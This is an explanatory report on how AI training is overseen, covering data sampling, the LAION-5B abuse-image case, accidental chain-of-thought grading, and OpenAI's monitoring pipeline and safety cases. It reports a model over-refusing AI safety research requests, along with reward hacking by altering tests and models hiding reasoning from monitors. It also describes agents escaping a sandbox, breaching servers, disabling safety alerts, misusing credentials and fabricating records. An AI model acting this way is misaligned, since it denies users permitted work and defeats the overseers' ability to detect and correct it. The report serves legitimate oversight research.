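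Expert examples should remain valuable as long as experts can do something that models cannot. Once a model does better than the experts, the job of providing examples disappears, and people also lose part of their ability to check the model, which is more concerning.

Writing rules and deciding when to stop a run depend less on skill. A model may draft a better rubric than its developer could, or spot trouble in a run sooner, but people still have to choose whether to accept the draft or act on the warning. They can give up that choice without saying so, as when a manager approves ten thousand model-written rubrics without reading any of them.

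## What checking a sample can find, and what it misses

People read very little of what a large model learns from. Contractors rate some conversations, engineers look at a few web pages after changing a filter, and software handles the rest. People can still oversee the training without seeing most of it.

The first half of this argument is true, but the second half follows only if oversight requires someone to see every item. In other fields it does not. To measure how long its light bulbs last, a factory has to burn them until they fail, so it tests a few and sells the rest. An auditor picks some of a company's invoices and traces each one to a delivery and a payment. She also checks the company's procedures, such as whether the employee who approves an invoice can also pay it. Most people would still say that the factory has quality control and that the company's accounts are audited.

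Oversight, as the word is used here, means people's ability to know what a training process is doing and to correct it. People can oversee four things:

- the rules, such as instructions to raters, written principles, rubrics and thresholds
- the data
- the scoring code, which computes rewards and determines what a grader can read
- the result, which is the trained model and how it behaves

People can read all the rules, unless they let models write thousands of rubrics. They can also read the scoring code, which can save a lot of other reading because one faulty line may affect millions of scores. But they can only sample the data. They can also only sample the model's behaviour, since no test covers everything users will ask.

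The argument therefore fails as stated, but its failure does not show that sampling works. Whether a sample reveals a fault depends on how common the fault is, which items the sample is drawn from, and whether the person checking would recognise it.

### How many items to check

Suppose a fraction p of all items has a fault, and a person checks n items picked at random. Each item is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty item is

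1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one item in 100 is faulty, checking 100 items gives a 63 per cent chance of finding a fault. For a 95 per cent chance, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the number of items needed is roughly

n = 3/p

The table gives more exact values. Its last row is the rate of suspected abuse images in the LAION-5B picture collection, discussed below.

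| Share of items with the fault | Items needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one in 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1% |
| 1 in 1.8 million | 5.4 million | 0.006% |

The formula does not include the size of the collection. About 300 random items are enough for a fault that affects 1 per cent of items, whether the collection holds a million or six billion. Sampling can therefore be practical even when a collection is too large to read in full.

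By the same rule, someone who checks 300 items and finds nothing wrong can be about 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the collection is faulty. But 1 per cent of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pictures is 58.5 million, so the collection could pass this check and still contain millions of faulty pictures.

The formula assumes that the reader always recognises a fault. If she does so only with probability d, the chance becomes

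1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

With 300 items and a fault rate of 1 per cent, a checker who recognises only half the faults she sees (d = 0.5) has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with 95 per cent if she recognised them all. If d is zero because nobody told her what to look for, checking more items will not help. Even experts can miss a fault they are looking for. OpenAI's engineers, for example, approved programming tasks whose tests later turned out to reject correct solutions.

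Random samples measure common problems very well. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) describes an audit of two picture collections, LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion pictures. The researchers drew 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one, and software scored each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive language.

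The follow-up study, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), compares the two collections, allowing for margins of error. It takes the highest rate of hateful content consistent with the smaller collection's sample and applies it to the larger collection. The result is still 865,000 images below the lowest estimate from the larger collection's own sample. That gap is too big to be an accident of sampling, so the larger collection had a higher rate of hateful content. But 865,000 images are only about 0.04 per cent of the larger collection, too small a difference for someone reading a few thousand captions to notice.

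The margins of error cover only chance differences between samples. If the software mistakes a harmless joke for hate, a larger sample will just contain more misjudged jokes. Auditing and cleaning such a collection also takes more time and money than putting it together, according to *Into the LAIONs Den*.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known fault in a training dataset was found through a tip, not a random sample. According to Fortune (2023), a researcher saw suspicious keywords in the image descriptions of a public dataset and suspected that it contained images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied misuse of the internet, began to investigate in September 2023.

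In December he reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which software had compiled from links on the public web. Outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them, as 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The suspected images made up one in every 1.8 million entries, so a random check would need to cover about 5.4 million pictures to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

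At two seconds per picture, this would take one person about a year and a half. A company could afford that, but the sample would contain only about three of the images, and the other 3,200 or so would remain in the collection. To remove nearly all of them this way, people would have to look at nearly every picture. It takes far less work to discover that a rare fault exists than to find every case of it. The checkers would also have to look at pictures that are illegal to possess.

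Thiel instead searched for the images directly. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short fingerprints like the ones that software uses to find duplicate web pages, for abuse images that people have reported. An ordinary cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA also recognises similar versions of a picture. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, describes combining both kinds of hash with two other methods: searching for pictures that resemble known ones, and using classifiers. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

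The researchers did not view the images. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a per cent of the collection. A random sample of that size would have contained about 18 of the 3,226 suspected images.

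A search like this can find only what its methods recognise, and a picture that nobody has reported has no hash on any list. Thiel's report calls its own count a "significant undercount", and IT World Canada lists the reasons: the lists of hashes are incomplete, some pictures had already disappeared from the web, the researchers had no access to LAION's original copies, and the classifiers make mistakes.

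### What LAION removed

LAION, the non-profit organisation that made the collection, took it offline on 19 December 2023. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) said it had filtered the links for illegal content before publishing them. The filters had missed the images that Thiel found.

On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. It had compared the hashes of its pictures with more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with another list from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 confirmed images, and removed them all without opening any of the links. LAION believes more than half of the links no longer worked.

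LAION also removed many more pictures that its software rated as probably unsafe. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 1 per cent of the original collection, and a stricter version leaves out about 3 per cent to remove most other sexual content as well. Anyone with the old collection can compare it with the new one and delete the missing links, but because the millions of missing links include so many harmless ones, they cannot tell which few led to abuse images.

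LAION's upper limit of 2,236 links covers only pictures that were on the organisations' lists by July 2024. The Stanford team suspected an undercount mainly because such lists are incomplete, and matching the collection against more lists cannot show how many unlisted pictures it contains. LAION's claim that the limit refutes reports of many thousands of such links is therefore too strong.

Deleting a link from LAION-5B does not change a model that has already trained on the picture. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, had trained on parts of the collection before the correction. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that developers had trained many commercial models on LAION-5B, although its makers had advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study.

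### Why graders should not read the chain of thought

The second case concerns the scoring code. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers usually try to keep graders from reading it.

Suppose a model working on a programming task writes, "I can't fix this, so I'll change the test," and then changes it. Anyone who reads the reasoning can see what happened. If the grader also reads it and gives the attempt a low score, the model can score better next time either by leaving the tests alone or by changing them without writing about it. The gradient steps may reinforce either behavior.

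*CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, describes reading a model's chain of thought (CoT) as a new way to spot misbehaviour. Until then, the only general remedy for reward hacking had been for people to watch what models did, which the researchers thought unlikely to keep up as models did longer and more complex work. They also found that training a model's reasoning to meet a standard, such as not thinking about reward hacking, did not stop all the misbehaviour and could teach the model to hide its intentions. They recommended against "strong optimization pressure" on the chain of thought, a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

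Not every developer follows this advice exactly. DeepSeek deliberately rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to avoid grading the chain of thought, but in 2026 both disclosed that they had accidentally graded it.

### Anthropic's 8 per cent

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical document it publishes with a model, to make clear that it still refrained from training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

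Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that the scoring code had been able to read the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error in some of the training environments caused this. The affected environments covered operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of tasks in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

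Before training, Anthropic checks environments for ways to hack the reward and for instructions that don't match what the reward measures, and it has fixed many faults as a result. But an environment can pass both checks even though its scoring code receives text it shouldn't.

A small random sample of what the scoring code received would almost certainly have included the error. At a rate of 8 per cent, 100 samples would have had a 99.98 per cent chance of including it, and 36 would have had a 95 per cent chance. Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety, estimates in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that noticing the error in the earlier models should have taken someone only a few hours.

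Redwood adds that the person checking must know that the chain of thought should not be there. Someone who has not been told this could read a hundred inputs, find reasoning in several of them and not realise that anything was wrong. Even if she had a one in ten chance of recognising the fault each time she saw it, she would have only a 55 per cent chance of catching it in 100 samples. Redwood guesses that several teams were building environments separately and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. Outsiders cannot confirm that, but it would explain how such a common fault lasted through three models.

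An earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6 was much harder to catch. According to Redwood, it exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, someone who checks 100 samples has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error, and would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. The affected episodes were concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood thinks they could still have influenced the model's behaviour.

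A better-chosen sample would have been more likely to find the problem. If all the affected episodes fell in the last hundredth of training, the rate there would be up to 1 per cent, and 300 samples from that part would be as likely to include an affected episode as 30,000 from the whole run. Redwood suggests directing some checks at especially influential parts of training for this reason. Sampling by environment would also help. If an error exposes the reasoning in every episode of an environment, checking one input from each environment is enough to find it, however few episodes the affected environment contributes.

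Software can do this check without anyone reading the inputs. Redwood proposes taking a random attempt, changing only the chain of thought and scoring the attempt again. If the score changes, the grader's input must have included the chain of thought. A language-model grader may give slightly different scores each time, so the software has to look for changes larger than the usual variation. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks to set up.

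The error's effect on Mythos Preview is uncertain. Anthropic says it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing its reasoning. In one test, researchers replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it was probably not hiding a code in its wording. In another test, called SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete a secret side task without being detected. It succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about zero for earlier models. This increase is small but real, but it can't be attributed to the error because Mythos Preview is also much more capable overall than those models.

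### OpenAI's scan of past training

On 8 May 2026 OpenAI announced, in a post shared by its president, Greg Brockman (2026), that it had found "a limited amount of accidental CoT grading" affecting released models. Redwood's post on Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of this kind of pressure, which was a reasonable but mistaken reading of the public evidence.

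OpenAI's staff had built a program that automatically detects when a grader can read a model's chain of thought. They ran it on earlier training runs and found that some graders, which were themselves language models, had been able to do this for several models in the GPT-5 series. These graders had scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. A check of 100 random attempts would have had a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of those attempts, and a check of 200 would have had a 95 per cent chance.

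The scan covered far more training than anyone could have read, but it searches only for one specific error, which somebody first had to think of and write a program to detect. A person reading a hundred attempts covers very little of the run but might notice something nobody had thought to search for.

OpenAI then looked for signs that the grading had done harm, and shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research before publishing it. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes three kinds of evidence.

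OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access to the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. Access to the reasoning therefore had no large effect on the scores.

OpenAI also measured how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought. The result stayed fairly constant through the affected parts of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training to check and found no effect on this measure. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

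Finally, OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought. In all but one, it graded more samples this way than it had when training any released model. The amounts of training tested did not change the properties OpenAI looked at, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

### Why Redwood was only partly reassured

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, and says the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. Its remaining doubts are about effects too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect.

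The comparison of graders, for example, has limited precision. Redwood thinks two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3 per cent of the time. If so, a 1 per cent change caused by reading the reasoning would be indistinguishable from ordinary disagreement. A run with very many attempts could still turn a weak preference in the grader into a noticeable change in the model.

Redwood describes how this could happen. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the attempts that these graders scored, and the graders mark down only those attempts. The model could gradually learn not to mention the wish. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so OpenAI's measure would not change. These graders scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so they would be marking down about one in 67,000 of all attempts.

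Redwood's review gives this share as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The mistake matters a little because the review then argues that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the amount used in almost all published research on how quickly such training damages a chain of thought. The correct figure weakens that argument. OpenAI does not publish how much reinforcement learning it does, so outsiders cannot tell whether the argument still holds.

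To have a 95 per cent chance of finding such an attempt, someone would need to read about 200,000 attempts chosen at random from the whole run. If she knew which attempts the faulty graders had scored, she would need to read only about 3,000 of those. They would have to come from early in the affected training, because the fault would gradually teach the model not to mention the wish, and later attempts would then contain no trace of it.

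Redwood thinks it unlikely that any of this happened and puts the chance that the models learned to suppress such statements at perhaps 3 per cent. OpenAI's staff also told Redwood they considered it unlikely, but could not share their reasons. Even if it did happen, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because a model generally needs to reason about a complicated action to carry it out. The larger problem would be losing early evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models trained on its output could inherit those goals, or the habit of not writing about them.

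How convincing the analysis is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds it very reasonable if the statements OpenAI made without showing its evidence are true, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes that the company selected its evidence to reassure people.

Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this one error. Training on an earlier model's output can pass on that model's unreliable reasoning. A model that learns to avoid certain statements in its answers may also start to avoid them in its reasoning, even if no grader reads that reasoning. Redwood considers it very plausible that both have a larger effect than the small amount of accidental grading, and neither would show up in a check of what the graders can read.

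### Choosing where to look

Developers are more likely to find problems if they use software to choose what people read. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic scored its environments for signs that they might teach a model to seek power. It checked whether each environment rewarded goals that reach far beyond the task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help a model score well. No environment rated highly for these signs, and people who reviewed the highest-rated ones found nothing worrying. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a similar approach, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth examining in safety tests.

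This directs people's limited time to the places where problems are most likely. But if the software gives a dangerous environment a low score, nobody will read it. Active learning has the same weakness when a model is confidently wrong. A modest random sample of the low-scoring items can show whether the software often makes this mistake, but it cannot rule out a few rare cases. Those can matter, because a small number of harmful documents can change how a large model behaves. Anthropic says it cannot definitively rule out such tampering with its data.

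Even reading all the training data would not reveal some faults. Anthropic warns that unbalanced data can teach a model the wrong lesson even when each example looks harmless. One of its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach the model to act safely as an agent. The model had learned to refuse requests with certain stylistic features, which some requests about safety research happened to share. A reviewer could have approved every example in those datasets, because each refusal may have been right for the request it answered.

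Anthropic found the cause by working backward from the result. It saw that the model refused too often, showed that the stylistic features affected how often it refused, and then corrected the balance. The fix involved no training examples about safety research.

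## Software that watches the training, and who checks it

A person who checks a sample of a training run leaves most of it unread. Software can read far more while the run is still going. Developers use language models for this because they can follow another model's work. Such a program, called a monitor, raises alerts rather than scoring attempts as a grader does.

### Reading the reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI warned against training on the chain of thought and tested how much reading it helps a monitor. They used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model, then OpenAI's most advanced, as it trained on programming tasks. They instructed GPT-4o to look for attempts that passed the tests without working code. One version of the monitor saw only the model's actions and final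 output, and the other also saw its reasoning.

To measure what each version missed, the researchers needed to know how often the model really cheated. They could count two hacks it had learned: ending a program before all the tests had run, and having tests skipped. Both spread to nearly every training environment and left recognisable phrases in the code, so a simple text search could find them afterwards.

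| | Monitor without the reasoning | Monitor with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both hacks together | 60% | 95% |
| Alerts that the text search confirmed | 81% | 77% |

Out of 1,000 such hacks, the first version would miss 400 and the second would miss 50. The last row makes both versions look worse than they were. Both checked for any kind of cheating, so a correct alert about a third kind of hack counted as a false alarm.

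People noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor detected them. The monitor found the skipped tests first, but the researchers think they would soon have seen those too, because a hack that occurs almost everywhere shows up in a small sample. A monitor is more useful for rarer hacks. This one detected the model reading the expected answers from a test file and writing empty functions where the tests were weak. Nobody has a full count of these rarer hacks, so the 95 per cent figure does not apply to them. The researchers found few that the monitor missed, but did not search systematically.

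In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a weaker model successfully monitored a stronger one, which is encouraging. The paper calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. It is much easier to notice that the programmer wrote "Let's hack" before writing the code.

This works only if the model writes such things down. OpenAI now says that its advanced models, including its 2026 flagship GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, according to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to its technical document, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A monitor that caught 95 per cent of the instances of two simple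 hacks in 2025 may therefore do worse on these models.

### From the first alert to a person

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an environment that should have isolated them from the internet, and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face. They did this during cybersecurity tests for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. The company then greatly expanded its monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the system as OpenAI presented it on 29 October:

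1. Probes, which are small classifiers, examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. OpenAI sets the probes to flag too much rather than too little. It also forwards a random 5 per cent of the activity that they do not flag.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
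3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the available transcripts and run code in isolation. Security investigators look for incidents that someone needs to stop, and alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying.
4. For sensitive work, including reinforcement learning, a further investigation compares the transcripts with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. A security investigator then decides whether to alert a person.

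Investigators need the longer history because actions that are each permitted can together have a result that nobody approved. OpenAI had already adopted this kind of review in July for models that work on one task for a long time.

The reviewer model checks reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models directly, without the probes. It checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

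The later steps exist mainly to remove false alarms. Suppose agents take a million turns in a day and 20 of them contain a real problem. Suppose also that the reviewer and the two kinds of investigation each pass on 95 per cent of the real problems they receive and 1 per cent of the harmless turns:

| | Real problems | Harmless turns |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 999,980 |
| After the reviewer model | 19 | 10,000 |
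| After the investigating agent | 18 | 100 |
| After the comparison with logs | 17 | 1 |

People would then receive 18 alerts instead of about 10,000, and almost all 18 would be real. But they would never see three real problems, because each step can miss a problem and no later step can recover it.

OpenAI estimated that the August version of the system added about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it monitored, for example to generate attempts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The figure is not a share of all the computing used in training, and it varies with the kind of work.

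### How fast people can step in

By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitored most of the work done by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI does not list pretraining, presumably because a model takes no actions while it learns to predict text.

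Urgent alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Under the rule announced in August, the teams should pause the affected activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Although all the traffic is monitored, false alarms are still common enough to limit who gets alerts and when. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at night. Alerts about other work go out during office hours, and OpenAI has turned off alerts for internal Codex traffic.

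The best evidence that the system works comes from September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome). The monitors did not prevent the breach, but they could limit it.

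OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from July with its new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it strengthened the monitors.

All these times come from the company itself. Diario TI found no independent validation of the replay and no detection rates in OpenAI's description. Without those rates, readers can't tell from one caught escape how many others the monitors would miss.

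Once someone decides to stop a job, stopping it is faster than finding the problem. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a service that OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After an order to stop, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs.

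### What happens to a flagged attempt

When a monitor flags an attempt, lowering the reward because of what the model wrote could teach it to hide its intentions, as with a grader that reads the reasoning. Removing the attempt from training could have a similar effect, because the model would still be rewarded for hacks that the monitor misses but never for hacks that it admits to.

OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in training. This means that training still makes a successful hack more likely until engineers repair the environment or the grader. Even repairs may slightly affect the reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that repairing only the faults a monitor finds could push a model towards hacks the monitor cannot find, though they had seen no evidence of this.

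### A safety case for a training run

An alert signals that something may have gone wrong in a run, but it doesn't show whether the run should have started. OpenAI has turned to safety cases for that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in safety-critical industries have long used them.

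*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asked developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop, and counted training as part of development. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

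The Indian Express lists the main safeguards in the proposal:

- AI agents clean the training datasets, and people review them and check their quality.
- Graders penalise attempts to exploit an environment, but they cannot see the model's reasoning.
- Developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits above which they block the run.
- Developers keep transcripts in storage that allows nobody to change a record once software has written it.
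- A live monitor catches as many harmful actions as possible, and can alert a person and pause the run.

The rule about graders is consistent with leaving the reward unchanged after an alert. A grader may lower a model's score for changing the tests, which is visible in the model's actions, but not for thinking about changing them. A developer could support a claim that no grader reads the reasoning by citing results from a program that searches for graders that do, like the one OpenAI used to discover that it had accidentally graded reasoning.

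Transcripts that cannot be altered protect an investigation from a model that tries to hide what it did and from an employee who edits a file by mistake, but they do not show that anyone has read them. Checks on datasets are also limited, because people can review only part of a large one and depend on the agents for the rest.

OpenAI also proposes that several senior managers review each safety case and that any of them can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or scores, so they can undo its effects. Tracing matters because a model can pass on traits through data that looks harmless.

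A veto is a stronger check than advice, but everyone who holds one works for the company that wants the model. By November, OpenAI required researchers to link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or the use of finished models.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has published more about checks before and after a run than about live monitoring. As described above, it screens training environments for ways to hack the reward and for signs that they teach a model to seek power, and it disclosed its own grading error after training. An earlier Anthropic sketch of safety cases covers arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI's proposal applies at an earlier stage, when the developer may still be able to change what the model learns.

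Google DeepMind has set out a technical approach to misuse and misalignment. Its safety framework sets alert thresholds, and when a model reaches a threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the response. Outsiders can learn from this who makes the decision, but little about what anyone checks while a model trains.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described monitors that resemble OpenAI's, in which probes that need little computing pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic designed its monitor to catch requests for help with weapons such as biological ones, and Google DeepMind designed its own for cyberattacks. Both are meant to detect people misusing a finished model, so their results don't show how well probes would catch a model misbehaving in training. Neither company seems to have published alert times or computing requirements for monitoring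 its training runs, though either may do more than it has described.

### Who checks the checkers?

Every step between a model in training and the person who receives an alert depends on other software, and most of that software is also trained. If people cannot check a model by reading all its work, they cannot check its monitor that way either. They could have a second monitor check the first, but then something has to check the second. The chain either goes on forever or stops at a model that people trust without checking.

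In practice, the greater worry is that the monitors make the same mistakes. A second monitor then adds little, just as labels from extra copies of one model add little. Monitors from one company may well share mistakes, because the company has trained them on similar data and with similar graders.

OpenAI accepts part of this objection. Its *How we measure alignment* admits that the company's monitors may miss misbehaviour. In September the company wrote that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Engadget, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). In October it disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts from an internal monitoring system, which it could not satisfactorily explain (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety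 Alerts*, 2026).

One reply is that the final check can be something other than a model. A network log records a connection whether or not the agent mentions it in its reasoning. In the 2025 study, the researchers counted the hacks with a plain text search and measured GPT-4o against that count. The study also shows that the evidence a monitor has can matter. Two monitors both used GPT-4o, and so had the same training, but with different evidence one caught 60 per cent of the hacks and the other 95 per cent.

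However, the version without the reasoning caught very few hacks that the other missed. Nearly all the benefit came from the reasoning, which newer models are better at controlling. Mowshowitz thinks monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now. Logs help detect escapes, but they are less useful for detecting a model that does poor work on purpose, because its connections may all be normal.

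Developers can also plant cases and count how many the monitor catches. If they plant 60 cases and it catches them all, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of cases of that kind. They do not need to know how the monitor works, so this part of the check needs no further monitor. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. Monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two sister models, Terra and Luna. The tests can therefore reveal differences between monitors, although OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol and says this explains part of the difference.

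Someone still has to think of the cases, and OpenAI gives this job partly to auditor agents, which change a task repeatedly to see whether a model will misbehave. They have found models using other people's credentials, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Such failures also let OpenAI test whether its safeguards would detect them. But the auditors are models too, and may miss the same things as the monitors.

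Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI expected them to behave better in tests than in real use, but models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to check respected warnings more often in real use. Planted cases can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

The third reply is to have people review a sample of the alerts. In the 2025 study, researchers who did this found that small jumps in the number of alerts often came from real hacks in badly protected environments. In September, a person was looking at the escape within minutes of the alert. Reviewing alerts shows how many are false, but to learn how many problems the monitors missed, people also have to look at activity that raised no alert.

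OpenAI's 5 per cent sample does part of this for the probes. If the reviewer model finds 20 real problems in the sample, the probes have probably missed about 400 in all. A problem that occurs once has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample, and it would have to occur 59 times to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing there at least once. The reviewer model also checks the sample first, so a person sees only what it flags. Frontier training runs skip the probes, so people would need a separate random sample of what the reviewer model did not flag in those runs.

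Outside reviewers can look for faults that OpenAI's own tests do not cover. According to Diario TI, they found gaps in the monitoring system as it stood in July, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

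## What people outside the company can verify

Thiel could search for abuse images in LAION-5B because the collection was public. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' training data, so most outsiders learn only what the companies choose or are legally compelled to disclose.

### What the law asks for

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it trained on. The summary follows a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, which groups sources into public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. A large company lists the 10% of scraped web domains from which it took the most data. It reports the amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens, so Llama 3's 15 trillion and DeepSeek-V4's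 33 trillion would fall in the same range.

A newspaper can learn from such a summary that a company scraped its site, but not which articles the filters kept. According to the Act's preamble, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should monitor compliance without a "work-by-work assessment" of the data for copyright. The office can request technical documentation that the public does not see, including descriptions of how the company obtained and cleaned its data and looked for bias.

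The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine the maker up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but companies do not have to meet them yet. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Companies also need suitable procedures for collecting, labelling and cleaning the data and checking it for bias. The article does not require a person to look at every example, and a company could use a random sample to support a claim about the data's error rate.

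Article 14 requires people to oversee a system in use, not its training. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article requires people to review individual results in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face. Two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for training examples.

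California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data since January 2026. They have to give a high-level summary of the datasets, including

- their sources or owners,
- the number of data points, for which a general range is enough,
- whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information,
- whether the developer bought or licensed them, and
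- how the developer cleaned or changed them.

Like Article 53, the law requires a developer to describe its data but not to hand it over. It sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on the state's general unfair competition law.

### How much developers disclose

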